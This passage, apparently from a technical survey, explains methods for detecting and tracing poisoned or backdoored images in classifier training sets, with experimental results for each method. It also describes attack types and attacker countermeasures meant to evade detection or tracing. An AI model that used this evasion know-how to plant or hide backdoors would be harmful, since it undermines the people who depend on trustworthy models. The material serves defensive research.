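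The method therefore doesn't need the poisons to shift the class average in one clear direction, though it still depends on the references covering the natural variety of the class. Yang and colleagues found that the method detected an average of 81% of poisons on CIFAR-10 and 37% on CIFAR-100. A 2026 version, SAM-Beatrix, trains the suspect model in a way that strengthens the activations linked to the backdoor. This raised the CIFAR-100 average to 69%, which is still too low for a defender to rely on.

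### FLARE and all the layers

Attacks can leave their traces at different depths. Hou and colleagues plotted the feature vectors of CIFAR-10 images layer by layer and found that, in an all-to-all patch attack, the poisons stood apart in the shallow and middle layers but not in the deep ones. A detector that reads only the last hidden layer misses such an attack. FLARE combines evidence from all the hidden layers in five steps:

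1. Convert each activation a into a measure of how ordinary it is, based on the density of a normal distribution:

   (1/√(2πσ²)) exp(−(a − μ)²/(2σ²))

The method scores each activation a using the mean μ and variance σ² that the network already stores for each channel. The score is small when a is unusually high or low. For each image, the method keeps the smallest score from each channel and joins the scores from all layers into one long vector. It then compresses the vectors and groups them by density across the whole dataset instead of class by class. Deep layers separate classes such as frogs and ships, which would split the clean images into many clusters, so the method drops the deepest layers one at a time until the clean images form a single stable cluster. Finally, it splits the dataset into two clusters and flags the more stable one.

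Stability here means

κ = λ_end − λ_start

where λ_start is the density level at which a cluster first appears and λ_end the level at which it breaks into smaller ones. Poisons that share a trigger should stay together over a wider range of densities than clean images, which vary naturally.

Working on the whole dataset removes the need to find a target class, so FLARE can handle attacks with many targets or none. Hou and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the dataset poisoned, show how much this matters:

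| Type of attack | Number of attacks | Poisons found by activation clustering | Poisons found by FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One target class | 8 | 0% to 99.9% | 98.1% to 100% |
| All-to-all | 7 | 0% to 0.04% | 95.8% to 100% |
| Random wrong labels | 7 | 0% to 0.7% | 80.5% to 100% |

FLARE flagged less than 0.3% of the clean images in each of these tests. It also worked at poisoning rates as low as 2% against the five attacks tested at different rates.

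Yang and colleagues' results are far worse. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned by SSBA, FLARE missed nearly all the poisons and flagged 49.7% of the clean images, so it had evidently chosen the wrong cluster. A more likely cause than the poisoning rate alone is FLARE's all-or-nothing last step, which keeps the poisons and deletes clean images if the poisons are in the less stable cluster. Hou and colleagues also used ResNet-18 and included SSBA in their tests at poisoning rates down to 2%. The method is also sensitive to the threshold for when to stop dropping layers. Raising it from 0.03 to 0.04 increased the false positive rate on the label-consistent attack from zero to 33.9%.

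FLARE is still worth running when a defender suspects an all-to-all attack, but it should not be the only detector. The defender should look at a sample of the flagged cluster before deleting it.

### SCR and a separate comparison for each image

Spectral signatures, SPECTRE and SCAn compare each image with summaries such as an average or a covariance. A varied class is hard to summarise this way, because a clean photo of a cat from above may be further from the class average than a faintly poisoned photo. SCR, the 2026 preprint by Yang and colleagues, instead builds a separate clean comparison for each image from trusted images of the same class.

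Let hᵢ be the suspect image's feature vector and gⱼ those of the references. SCR looks for the weights αᵢⱼ that minimise

‖hᵢ − Σⱼ αᵢⱼ gⱼ‖² + λ‖αᵢ‖², where αᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ αᵢⱼ = 1

The conditions on the weights make the reconstruction a blend of real clean images. The term with λ discourages it from relying too heavily on any one of them. SCR then keeps the part that the blend can't explain, called the residual:

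rᵢ = hᵢ − Σⱼ αᵢⱼ gⱼ

This helps in the worked example where spectral signatures failed, because it removes the vertical variation that hid the poisons. With one reference at (0, 1), another at (0, −1), and λ set to zero, the references reproduce every clean image exactly, leaving a residual of (0, 0). Their closest approximation to a poison at (1, 0) is an equal blend at (0, 0), which leaves a residual of (1, 0).

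Real references never cover a class perfectly, so some clean images also have large residuals. Yang and colleagues therefore look for a shift that many residuals share. For each class they fit a mixture of two groups:

p(r) = (1 − π) N(r; 0, I) + π N(r; u, I)

N(r; u, I) is a normal distribution centred on u, with the same variance in every direction. The first group is centred on zero, where clean residuals should lie. The second is centred on an unknown shift u and contains a share π of the images. The expectation-maximisation algorithm estimates u and π by alternating between calculating how likely each image is to belong to each group and refitting the groups.

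This always produces some shift, even in a clean class, so SCR next screens the classes. It measures the strength of each shift as

U_c = ‖u_c‖/√d

where d is the length of the feature vector, and calculates

Z_c = (U_c − median U) / MAD

MAD is the median distance of the classes' strengths from their median. Only classes with Z_c above 10 go on to the next stage. If the median strength were 0.20 and the MAD 0.01, a class would need a strength above 0.30. SCR keeps every image in the other classes.

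In the remaining classes, each image's score is the length of its residual along the shared direction:

sᵢ = rᵢ·u/‖u‖

The trusted images supply the cut-off. SCR reconstructs each of them from the other references, scores the residuals along the same direction and calculates their average s̄ and standard deviation σ̂. It flags a suspect image if its score exceeds

τ = s̄ + t σ̂ √(1 + 1/m)

where m is the number of references in the class and t comes from the Student distribution, which allows for the uncertainty of small samples. The default setting aims for a false alarm rate of 1%. With 30 references, τ is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. With three, it is about eight, and many poisons could fall below it.

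This is one reason why very small reference sets work badly. The other is that a few images can't represent the variety of a class. Yang and colleagues tried between 3 and 50 references per class and found that the true positive rate improved little beyond about 30, although adding more continued to reduce false alarms.

### What each part of SCR contributes

The researchers removed or replaced one part of the method at a time. The table gives the average true positive rate, then the average false positive rate.

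| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99.7% / 2.0% | 99.9% / 0.4% | 99.8% / 0.2% |
| Subtract the average reference | 90.5% / 0.6% | 77.5% / 0.01% | 44.4% / 0.04% |
| Subtract the nearest reference | 18.1% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Subtract the average of the five nearest | 80.1% / 0.4% | 88.4% / 0.01% | 65.6% / 0.04% |
| Score by the total length of the residual | 70.2% / 0.7% | 16.0% / 0.02% | 25.5% / 0.03% |
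| No class screening | 99.8% / 47.1% | 99.9% / 56.2% | 99.8% / 63.0% |

The blend matters most on the datasets with many small classes. On Tiny ImageNet, replacing it with the average reference cuts the detection rate by more than half. Scoring by total length does even worse there, which supports looking for a shared direction rather than large residuals in general.

Without class screening, the false positive rate rises from at most 2% to between 47% and 63%. Yang and colleagues explain that SCR fits the direction u to the suspect images themselves, so u reflects accidental patterns in them. Even clean suspect images then score higher along u than the independent references.

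The same bias probably affects the classes that SCR does screen. On CIFAR-10, the full method wrongly flags about 2% of clean images on average. That is roughly 950 images, equal to about a fifth of one class. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the false positives average more than two-fifths of the size of one class. These shares are far above the intended 1%, although the false positives are a small part of the whole dataset. A developer who needs good accuracy in every class should review the flagged images before deleting them.

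SCR's published results are otherwise the strongest of any method in this section. It found at least 98% of the poisons in all 30 combinations of attack and dataset. On the three unpoisoned datasets, it flagged no classes and removed no images. Its average detection rate was above 98.9% for each of four network designs. These results come from the team that designed SCR, and other researchers may find weaknesses, as they did with FLARE.

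SCR assumes that the attacker has a single target class. Its screening step compares each class with the median class, so it can find one unusual class among many normal ones. An all-to-all attack would shift every class and raise the median shift too, so no class would stand out and SCR would probably keep the whole dataset. A clean result from SCR is therefore not evidence against such an attack. The paper leaves more general attacks with several targets to future work.

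### Deep k-NN for triggerless attacks

The poisons in a triggerless attack don't share a trigger, so there may be no common shift for SCR or the spectral methods to find. Many of them can instead be detected by comparing their labels with those of their neighbours in feature space. For example, an altered dog image that helps get a fish classified as a dog has a feature vector close to that of the fish, and so to those of other fish, but its label is "dog". Deep k-NN looks for such mismatches between an image's label and its neighbours' labels. Guo and colleagues describe it as a defence against two clean-label attacks, feature collision and convex polytope.

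The method flags an image if its label differs from the most common label among its k nearest neighbours in feature space. Suppose k is 9 and the altered dog's nearest neighbours are seven fish and two dogs. The most common label is "fish", so the defender removes the image.

The choice of k depends on how many poisons surround the target. If there are q of them with the same label, the nearest neighbours of any one may include the other q − 1. Clean images can outvote them only if

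k > 2(q − 1)

and enough clean images of a single class lie nearby. With 50 poisons, k has to be at least 99. With 500, it has to be at least 999, which is possible on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100, whose classes are too small. A large k also has a cost, because it reaches beyond the immediate neighbourhood and can flag unusual clean images whose own class is sparse in that region.

The feature vectors should come from a network that has not trained on the suspect labels, because the suspect model may have learned to place the altered dog image back among the other dog images. If the final product will use a frozen, pretrained network, that network is the best choice, since these attacks work by placing the poisons and the target close together in its feature space.

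Deep k-NN works less well against gradient matching, as the neighbour check in Han and colleagues' benchmark showed, and against clean-label backdoors, because the poisoned images have the same labels as their neighbours. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can run SCR on the suspect model's features and deep k-NN on an independent network's features. The second check needs no further training if a suitable network already exists.

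## Scoring images by how a model learns and predicts them

Besides examining feature vectors, a defender can record how quickly the suspect model fits each image's label, or check whether its prediction for the image stays the same under a disturbance. These signals don't require poisoned images to form a group within a class, so they can work where clustering fails. But each depends on another assumption about how backdoors behave, and most fail against at least one published attack.

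### How quickly a model fits each image

Under a plain patch attack, the loss on the poisoned images falls early in training. The poisons share a trigger and a label, so an update that helps the network fit one also helps it fit the others. With 500 poisons, a single pass through the data pushes the weights 500 times in much the same direction. Fitting one photo of a frog helps the network much less with photos of frogs taken from other angles.

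Anti-backdoor learning (ABL), a defence that acts during training, assumes that models learn poisoned images faster than clean ones, so it flags the images with the lowest losses in the early epochs. Gao, Peng and colleagues plotted the losses under three attacks on CIFAR-10, and the assumption held for only one. When the trigger worked on every class, the poisons' loss stayed below that of the clean images. When it worked on only one source class, the losses overlapped and the poisons' loss was often higher. Under Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor, the poisons' loss was higher throughout, so removing the images learned first would have deleted clean images and kept the poisons. In tests by Qi and colleagues, the trigger of TaCT, a source-specific attack, still worked 99.0% of the time on models trained with ABL.

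### Telltale and the shape of the loss curve

Telltale, the cleaner that Gao, Peng and colleagues built in response, examines how an image's loss changes over time instead of how low it is at one moment. It has five steps:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way and record every image's loss at each epoch.
2. Find the point where the loss on separate validation images levels off, and discard the part of each curve before it. In one run of 120 epochs, this left the last 28.
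3. Compress what remains of each curve with an autoencoder, a network that learns to squeeze a sequence into a shorter list of numbers from which it can rebuild the original.
4. Apply a Fourier transform, which rewrites the list as a sum of waves.
5. Group the results with a clustering algorithm called DBSCAN and flag the images that fall outside the main group.

For a list of T numbers x₀, x₁, and so on, the fourth step calculates

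X_k = Σₜ xₜ e^(−2πikt/T)

for each k from 0 to T − 1. The amplitude |X_k| is the strength of the wave that completes k cycles over the list, and the phase is where in its cycle that wave starts.

The lists (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) show why this can help. Each has a single spike, but in a different place, so they are far apart by an ordinary distance. Both have an amplitude of 1 at every frequency, and only their phases differ. Two poisons whose losses fluctuate in the same way at different times could therefore end up closer together. The analogy is loose, because Telltale transforms the compressed list instead of the losses themselves.

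The experiments support Telltale's steps better than the theory does. Without the Fourier transform, Telltale found 83.3% of the poisons from a backdoor that worked on every class and flagged 40.1% of the clean images. The full method found at least 97% of the poisons in similar tests and flagged less than 0.3% of the clean images. Discarding the early part of the curve mattered most for Narcissus, where it raised the detection rate from 84% to 96% and cut the false positive rate from 4.34% to 0.61%. DBSCAN mattered for unpoisoned data because it doesn't require the number of groups in advance. K-means, set to find two groups, flagged 51% of a clean dataset.

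On CIFAR-10, Telltale found between 97.2% and 99.9% of the poisons from four dirty-label attacks, including WaNet's warps and SSBA's individual triggers. It found 97.4% of the poisons from a source-specific attack. Some of the poisons it missed were probably harmless, since the suspect model did not assign 40 of the 67 missed WaNet poisons to the attacker's class.

The paper's headline figures, a detection rate of at least 95.52% and a false positive rate of at most 0.61%, don't hold for all its experiments. Telltale found 94.65% of the poisons in a set of spoken digits, and it flagged 1.24% of an unpoisoned CIFAR-10, or about 620 images. The 96% detection rate for the Narcissus attack also looks less impressive to someone who has to review the flagged images. The attack used 25 poisons, and Telltale flagged 24 of them along with about 305 clean images.

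Telltale also works when there are no classes, because every kind of training produces a loss. The researchers trained a network to estimate ages from photographs of faces, after pasting a white square on 1% of the pictures and changing their recorded ages to 50. Telltale found all the altered pictures and wrongly flagged 0.04% of the others. SCR and activation clustering would need modification to run on such a dataset, since they compare images within a class.

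Telltale was not tested on triggerless attacks, whose poisons share no trigger that would give their loss curves a common shape, or on poisons designed to imitate the loss curves of clean images. The one adaptive attack in the paper, Adap-Blend, was built to hide poisons among the feature vectors of clean images, but Telltale doesn't use feature vectors. It found 95.3% of those poisons, although its false positive rate rose to almost 2%.

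### Predictions that change too little

A defender can also wait until training is over and test how firmly the model holds each prediction. PSBD, from 2025, does this by switching off random activations, a technique called dropout. It compares the probability of the predicted class with dropout off, p(x), and its average over K runs with dropout on:

shift(x) = p(x) − (1/K) Σₖ pₖ(x)

Suppose a model gives a clean image of a truck a probability of 0.95 for "truck", and dropout lowers this to 0.55 on average, a shift of 0.40. A truck image with the trigger patch might get 0.99 for "frog" without dropout and 0.97 with it, a shift of only 0.02. PSBD flags the second image as suspicious because the trigger was strong enough to produce the same answer with part of the network disabled.

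This approach assumes that a trigger supports its class more firmly than ordinary content does. The assumption fails for some clean-label attacks, including SIG and BAAT, because the ordinary content of their poisoned images supports the same class as the trigger. It also leads to false alarms, since the network may classify an easy, typical frog as firmly as a truck with a trigger patch.

STRIP, the input filter that blends each image with others, tests for a similar property and can run on a training set. Qi and colleagues set it to flag about 10% of clean images. On CIFAR-10, it flagged every image with a BadNets patch, but only 14% of those with a translucent overlay and 4.3% of the WaNet poisons. Flagging images at random would have found about 10% of each.

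The detector's results against SSBA averaged 67.4% over three experiments, with a standard deviation of 45.8 percentage points, so it worked well in some runs and very badly in others. A defender who has trained only one suspect model can't tell whether the detector worked well on it, so repeating the test with another random seed is worthwhile.

### Predictions that change too much

Denoising an image may erase a trigger that dropout leaves intact. *UltraClean* (Zhao and Lao, 2023) therefore looks for the opposite sign of poisoning, a prediction that changes sharply after light smoothing. It makes two smoothed copies of each training image, one with a median filter and one with non-local means. The median filter replaces each pixel with the median of the pixels around it, which removes isolated specks. Non-local means replaces each pixel with an average that gives more weight to pixels with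 similar surroundings.

The suspect model classifies all three versions. If v is its list of class probabilities for the original, and v₁ and v₂ are its lists for the copies, the score is

s = ‖v − v₁‖₁ + ‖v − v₂‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ means the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose the model gives a patched truck 0.98 for "frog" and 0.02 for "truck", but gives both smoothed copies 0.10 and 0.90. Each copy contributes 0.88 + 0.88 = 1.76, so the score is 3.52 out of a possible 4. A clean frog whose probability slips from 0.95 to 0.90, with the rest going to a single other class, scores 0.20.

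This comparison needs the network because the difference between a poisoned image and its smoothed copy can be slight in the pixels but grows as it passes through the layers. Smoothing alone was also a poor defence, since a patch backdoor still worked about 90% of the time when Zhao and Lao trained directly on smoothed images.

UltraClean removes a fixed share of the dataset, starting with the highest scores. With the share set at 30%, it found 94.4% to 99.8% of the poisons from four dirty-label attacks on CIFAR-10. That meant discarding 15,000 images, which cost at most about two percentage points of accuracy. A test with 2,000 poisons from the label-consistent attack shows why the share has to be so large:

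| Share of dataset removed | Poisons found | Poisons left | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2,000 | 99.98% |
| 10% | 88.80% | 224 | 74.95% |
| 20% | 94.65% | 107 | 52.94% |
| 30% | 97.40% | 52 | 1.59% |

Finding nearly 95% of the poisons left a backdoor that still worked more than half the time.

The method did well against a hidden-trigger attack on ImageNet, in which the poisons carry almost invisible noise instead of the trigger itself. The training set contained 400 poisons among more than a million images. Discarding the images with the top 4% of scores removed 334 of the poisons and reduced the ASR from 48% to zero with almost no loss of accuracy, but it also removed tens of thousands of clean images.

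The assumption fails for SIG, probably because smoothing removes specks more readily than regular waves. In a set of traffic signs with 148 SIG poisons, deleting 10% of the images removed 9.5% of the poisons, slightly less than the 10% expected from random deletion. Deleting 30% removed 39.9%. The ASR fell from 51.5% to 1.9%, but accuracy also fell, from 95.5% to 88.5%. Zhao and Lao did not compare this with deleting 30% of the images at random, so it's unclear how much of the fall in ASR was due to the scores.

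### The case for interfering with training

All these detectors depend on an ordinary training run to produce a difference between poisoned and clean images. Qi and colleagues argue that this dependence is the main weakness of the post-hoc workflow, because the defender cannot control how clear the difference will be.

Once the attacker has handed over the data, the defender controls the images, the network and the training procedure, which Qi and colleagues call a "home field" advantage. The defender can therefore train a model for inspection in a way the attacker doesn't expect. The ideal inspection model gets nearly every clean image wrong but still responds to the trigger as the attacker intended.

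Their method, confusion training, tries to produce exactly this model. It needs a small set of trusted images, 2,000 by default on CIFAR-10, and gives them wrong labels on purpose. The full procedure is a loop:

1. Train a model normally on the suspect dataset.
2. Take a random batch of suspect images with their given labels and a random batch of trusted images. Give each trusted image a random label other than its own.
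3. Update the model on both batches, with far more weight on the mislabelled trusted images. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 6,000 updates, choosing new wrong labels every time.
4. Calculate the loss of every image in the original dataset. Keep the half with the lowest losses and start again from step 1 with those images.
5. Continue for six rounds, keeping a fifth of the original dataset after the second round, then 1/25, 1/50 and 1/100.
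6. Use the final model to classify the whole original dataset. In each class that appears to be a target, flag the images whose given label matches the model's prediction.

The loss in step 3 is

[L(suspect batch) + (λ − 1) L(mislabelled batch)] / λ

with λ set to 20, so the mislabelled images carry 95% of the weight. A clean frog in the suspect batch pulls the model towards the answer "frog", while the trusted frogs pull it much harder towards anything else. The model can't memorise the wrong labels because they keep changing. But none of the trusted images contains the trigger, so they do nothing to contradict the rule that links the trigger to the target class.

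The trusted images don't need labels, because the model from ordinary training is accurate enough on clean images to identify the label that step 2 should avoid.

The repeated rounds concentrate the poisons. Suppose there are 150 among 50,000 images, a rate of 0.3%, and all of them survive every selection. The next five rounds would train on the following sets:

| Round | Images | Poisoning rate |
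|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25,000 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 10,000 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 2,000 | 7.5% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 15% |
| 6 | 500 | 30% |

By the last round, the model sees the trigger often and has few clean images left to learn the normal task from.

To find target classes for step 6, the method splits each class into images whose labels the model reproduces and images whose labels it doesn't. It then compares how well the feature vectors are described by one normal distribution for the whole class and by a separate one for each group. If the separate distributions more than double the average likelihood per image, the method treats the class as a target.

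### How well confusion training works

Qi and colleagues tested 14 attacks on four datasets, but not every attack on every dataset. The main results, averaged over three runs, were:

| Dataset | Attacks | Poisons found | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11 | 96.0% to 100% | 0.3% to 3.5% |
| German traffic signs | 9 | 94.2% to 100% | 0% to 2.6% |
| ImageNet | 3 | 99.5% to 100% | 0.1% |
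| Ember, a set of malware and harmless programs | 2 | 99.8% to 99.9% | 3.0% |

After retraining, the ASR was below 5% in every image test in the table. After cleaning ImageNet with ResNet-18, Qi and colleagues also trained a vision transformer, a much larger network of a different design, on the remaining images. The transformer reached about 80% accuracy, and none of the three triggers worked on it.

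The remaining attack rotates the image instead of adding anything to it. Confusion training found 83.6% of these poisons, and 86.6% of those in an extra test with an all-to-all patch attack. Both rates are well below those in the table, but retraining reduced the ASR to 7.2% and 5.7%, respectively.

The procedure took 150 minutes for CIFAR-10 on one graphics card, compared with 77 minutes for spectral signatures. Six rounds don't take six times as long as one, because the datasets shrink and their sizes add up to 1.77 times the original. The choice of network matters more than in ordinary training. ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 gave steady results, while VGG16 and DenseNet121, which are harder to train, often failed.

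Having too few trusted images mainly causes false alarms. With 250 trusted images instead of 2,000 on CIFAR-10, the method still found at least 84% of the poisons but flagged as many as 21% of the clean images. A small set can't represent the full variety of clean images, so the model continues to fit some clean images.

Narcissus breaks the method's main assumption, which is that the model can still learn the trigger after losing the normal task. Gao, Peng and colleagues found that confusion training caught only three of the 25 Narcissus poisons (12%). The attack's trigger is a pattern that a network already treats as evidence for the class, so interference that destroys the normal task probably weakens the response to the trigger too. The small number of poisons may also have contributed, since Qi and colleagues found that detection got worse against several attacks at a poisoning rate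 of 0.1%.

This result complicates the case against waiting until after training to look for poisoned images. Telltale trains its model in the ordinary way and did far better against Narcissus in the same test. A defender who controls training has more options, but a badly chosen change to training can remove a signal that ordinary training would have preserved.

### ASSET and its two opposed objectives

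ASSET also interferes with training, but it tries to make the poisons hard to fit instead of easy. It lowers the loss on a trusted set B, then raises the same loss on the whole suspect dataset D. If a share p of D is poisoned, the average loss on D is

L(D) = (1 − p) L_clean + p L_poison

In simplified form, ASSET tries to minimise L(B) − L(D). If the trusted images are typical of the clean ones, L(B) is close to L_clean, and

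L(B) − L(D) ≈ p (L_clean − L_poison)

The two objectives largely cancel out on clean images, so together they mainly raise the loss on poisoned images. The defender therefore flags the images with the highest losses.

The formula also suggests why an unpoisoned dataset causes problems. When p is zero, there is no systematic difference between B and D, so the training can only exploit accidental ones. Gao, Peng and colleagues compared ASSET with confusion training and their own method on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the share of poisoned images found, then the share of clean images flagged.

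| Test | ASSET | Confusion training | Telltale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 90.7% / 1.5% | 12.0% / 8.3% | 95.5% / 0.6% |
| Source-specific patch | 73.4% / 37.5% | 96.8% / 2.4% | 97.6% / 0.5% |
| Adap-Blend | 65.3% / 24.6% | 93.5% / 4.9% | 95.3% / 2.0% |
| No poisons | 37.0% flagged | 6.6% flagged | 1.2% flagged |

ASSET did well against Narcissus, which suggests that raising the loss on poisons can work where confusion training fails. It did poorly against the source-specific attack, missing over a quarter of the poisons and discarding more than a third of the clean images. It discarded almost as many clean images when there were no poisons.

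These figures come from the developers of a competing method and may understate how well the other two methods work. Qi and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 2.2% for confusion training on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, a third of the rate in the table. A difference of that size is too small to explain ASSET's failures, but a defender who already uses ASSET should test it on trusted data before abandoning it.

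### Detectors that someone else has trained

With a ready-made detector, the defender doesn't have to train a suspect model. Qi and colleagues tried a classifier already trained to recognise traces of a backdoor trigger in an image's spatial frequencies. A sharp-edged patch or a layer of fine noise adds high frequencies that natural pictures contain less of. The classifier doesn't use the image's label, so it doesn't matter whether the label is right or whether the backdoor works on one class or all of them.

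On CIFAR-10, the detector found every poisoned image from BadNets, the label-consistent attack and TaCT, while flagging about 1% of the clean images. With TaCT, the false positive rate was 0.3 percentage points higher than on unpoisoned data. TaCT's cover samples made up 0.3% of the dataset, so the detector probably flagged them too.

The opposite happened with WaNet, an attack that warps images instead of adding a pattern. The detector found only 6.1% of the poisons. It also flagged 10.8% of the clean images, compared with 0.8% when there was no attack. Covers made up 10% of the poisoned dataset, so the detector had probably removed most of them and left most of the poisons in. After retraining, the attack still worked 86.3% of the time.

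The detector also failed on traffic signs, an unfamiliar kind of picture. It flagged 34.4% of an unpoisoned set, and under the WaNet attack it flagged a smaller share of the poisoned images than of the clean ones. A defender can easily check for this problem by running the ready-made detector on trusted images from the same source as the dataset. If it flags a third of them, its results on the dataset are of very little use.

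## Working from a confirmed poison or a known misclassification

The detectors described so far are used when the defender doesn't know whether anyone has attacked the dataset. But if a deployed model has misclassified an image in a way that suggests an attack, the defender can look for the training images that caused the error. If an investigator has already found a few poisoned images, the defender can look for others that resemble them.

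### Tracing a wrong answer with Poison Forensics

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) traces a single misclassification back to the poisoned images that caused it. The defender supplies the misclassified image, the label the model gave it, the model and the whole training set.

Shan and colleagues first tried an existing tool, the influence function, which estimates how much each training image contributed to a prediction. Against a patch backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model, its precision and true positive rate were both below 69%. On ImageNet, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics cards. They attribute the poor accuracy to poisons acting as a group. The attacker had patched about 5,000 images, so removing any one of them barely changes the model.

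Their own method discards groups of innocent images until only the poisons remain:

1. For every training image, estimate how the weights of the last layer would change if the model unlearned that image.
2. Use these estimates to divide the images into two clusters with k-means.
3. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy to unlearn one of the clusters.
4. Run the copy on the misclassified image. If the wrong answer has not become weaker, discard the cluster as innocent. Otherwise, test the other cluster.
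5. Repeat from step 2 with the remaining images. When neither cluster passes the test, stop and report what is left as the poisons.

To unlearn a cluster D₁, the method adjusts the weights to minimise

Σ ℓ(F(x), u) over D₁ + Σ ℓ(F(x), y) over all other training images

where F is the model, ℓ the loss, y an image's label and u an answer that gives every class the same probability. The copy becomes uncertain about the images in the cluster and still fits everything else. Step 1 only needs the gradient of ℓ(F(x), u) for each image, which costs far less than unlearning the images one by one.

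In the step 4 test, removing clean images should strengthen the attack because it raises the poisoned share of what remains, while removing the poisons should weaken it. In the CIFAR-10 patch test, the average loss for the attacker's label was 0.09 before any unlearning (a probability of about 91% for that label), 0.02 after the copy unlearned an innocent cluster (98%) and 6.91 after it unlearned a poisoned one (0.1%).

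Shan and colleagues averaged their results over 1,000 misclassifications for each row of this table:

| Attack | Dataset | Precision | Poisons found | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| BadNets patch | ImageNet | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
| Patch with an optimised pattern | 2.6 million faces | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
| Real eyeglasses as the trigger | 762 faces | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
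| Bullseye polytope | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
| Bullseye polytope | ImageNet | 99.3% | 97.4% | 202 |
| Gradient matching | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21 |
| Gradient matching | ImageNet | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 600,000 program files | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

The first three attacks are dirty-label and the other three are clean-label. Clean-label poisons took longer to isolate. The method averaged 10.7 rounds for bullseye polytope on CIFAR-10, where the poisons lay in the gaps between groups of clean images, compared with 3.2 for the patch. The only clean-label backdoor in the table attacks a malware classifier, so the results don't cover image backdoors such as Narcissus.

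The poisons that the method missed seem to have contributed little to the attack. When the researchers deleted the missed eyeglasses images and repeated the attack, its success rate fell by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they deleted the same number of poisons at random.

Knowing the misclassified image helped most with the harder attacks. Spectral signatures, which don't use that image, did nearly as well against the two patch attacks but had a precision of only 43% against the eyeglasses attack. Neural Cleanse reconstructed no trigger for the eyeglasses attack.

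Tracing finds only the poisoned images that caused the failure the defender has seen. If a second attacker has poisoned the same dataset for another purpose, tracing will probably classify those images as clean, so the defender should still run an ordinary detector on the remaining images.

### Telling an attack from an ordinary mistake

Models also make mistakes without any poisoning. Some are ordinary errors, and others are caused by an evasion attack, in which the attacker alters only the image submitted to the finished model. The first round of tracing can help distinguish both kinds of mistake from poisoning. Both depend on the exact position of the boundary between classes. Unlearning either large cluster should shift that boundary and weaken the wrong answer, so the method discards neither cluster and reports no poisoning.

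Shan and colleagues tested the method for false alarms using 100 images for each of four evasion attacks on each of their five datasets, plus 100 ordinary errors per dataset. It produced none. Zero false alarms among 500 ordinary errors is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, so a service that makes 10,000 mistakes a day could see as many as 60 false alarms if its operators traced every mistake. Operators would do better to trace errors that already look suspicious, such as a confident wrong answer from which somebody profits.

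An attacker might also stage a failure so that tracing points to an innocent data supplier. Shan and colleagues did not test these "false flag" attacks, but they advise having a person confirm the result before anyone acts on it. They also note that even a correct list of poisons identifies a culprit only if there are reliable records of where each image came from.

### Attempts to defeat the tracing

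The researchers also played the attacker, with full knowledge of the training data, the model and the tracing method. They could change each pixel value in the poisons by up to 10% of its range. The table shows the strongest version of each countermeasure that still left a working attack on the face-recognition model. The last row gives the minimum across all the attacks they tested.

| Countermeasure | Attack success rate | Precision | Poisons found |
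|---|---|---|---|
| Make the poisons' gradients resemble those of clean images | 28.3% | 95.9% | 96.7% |
| Add 10,000 harmless images that fill the gap between poisons and clean images | 21.0% | 94.1% | 98.7% |
| Split the poisons into two separate groups | 97.1% | 97.3% | 96.9% |
| Combine two triggers in one input | Not given | Over 98.4% | Over 98.4% |

The first two countermeasures damaged the attack far more than the tracing. Against bullseye polytope, ten filler images cut the attack success rate from 86.1% to 13.1%, while tracing precision fell only from 98.4% to 94.3%. Splitting the poisons left the attack intact but failed to hide them, because poisons with the same trigger and label stayed too close together.

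Shan and colleagues say in their overview that no countermeasure lowered precision or the true positive rate by as much as four points, but in their detailed results the 10,000 filler images lowered precision by 5.7 points. The method also remained effective against TaCT, the source-specific attack. When the attacker could poison up to half of the dataset, precision stayed above 95% and the method still found over 92% of the poisons.

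### Measuring influence image by image

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, offer another explanation for why influence estimates fail, and a way to correct them without giving up on individual images. A common estimate adds up, over several saved copies of the model from different points in training,

(η/b) gᵢ · g

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on training image i, g the gradient for the misclassified image with its wrong label, η the learning rate and b the batch size. The product is large when a training step on image i would also have made the wrong answer more likely. Gradient-matching attackers exploit the same relationship when they make their poisons.

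The difficulty is that a gradient becomes very short once the model fits an image well. Models often fit poisons extremely well because the trigger is simple, so the estimate ranks them as unimportant. Hammoudeh and Lowd's corrected version, called gradient aggregated similarity or GAS, divides each gradient by its length:

GAS = Σ (η/b) (gᵢ · g) / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖g‖)

Suppose the misclassified image has the gradient (1, 0), a poison has (0.01, 0) and an unusual clean image has (3, 4). The dot products with the misclassified image's gradient are 0.01 for the poison and 3 for the clean image, so the clean image appears 300 times as influential. After dividing by gradient length, the poison scores 1 and the clean image scores 0.6.

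In a deliberately easy test, Hammoudeh and Lowd added 150 handwritten zeros, labelled "airplane", to 10,000 pictures of frogs and airplanes. The trained network classified every new zero as an airplane, while a network trained without the added zeros divided zeros almost evenly between the two classes. None of the four standard estimates consistently placed the training zeros among the five most influential images, but the corrected versions did.

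This is consistent with the group explanation. Each poison has a low loss partly because the model learns the same rule from the others, so a group effect can produce the small gradients that distort the estimate.

### Removing images until the error stops

To turn the scores into a cleaning method, Hammoudeh and Lowd convert each one into

σᵢ = (vᵢ − μ) / Q

where vᵢ is the GAS score of image i, μ the median score and Q a measure of spread that a minority of extreme values can't distort. They remove every image with σᵢ above a cut-off, retrain and run the new model on the misclassified image. If the error persists, they recalculate the scores and remove more images, lowering the cut-off if necessary. The process stops when the model no longer gives the attacker's answer.

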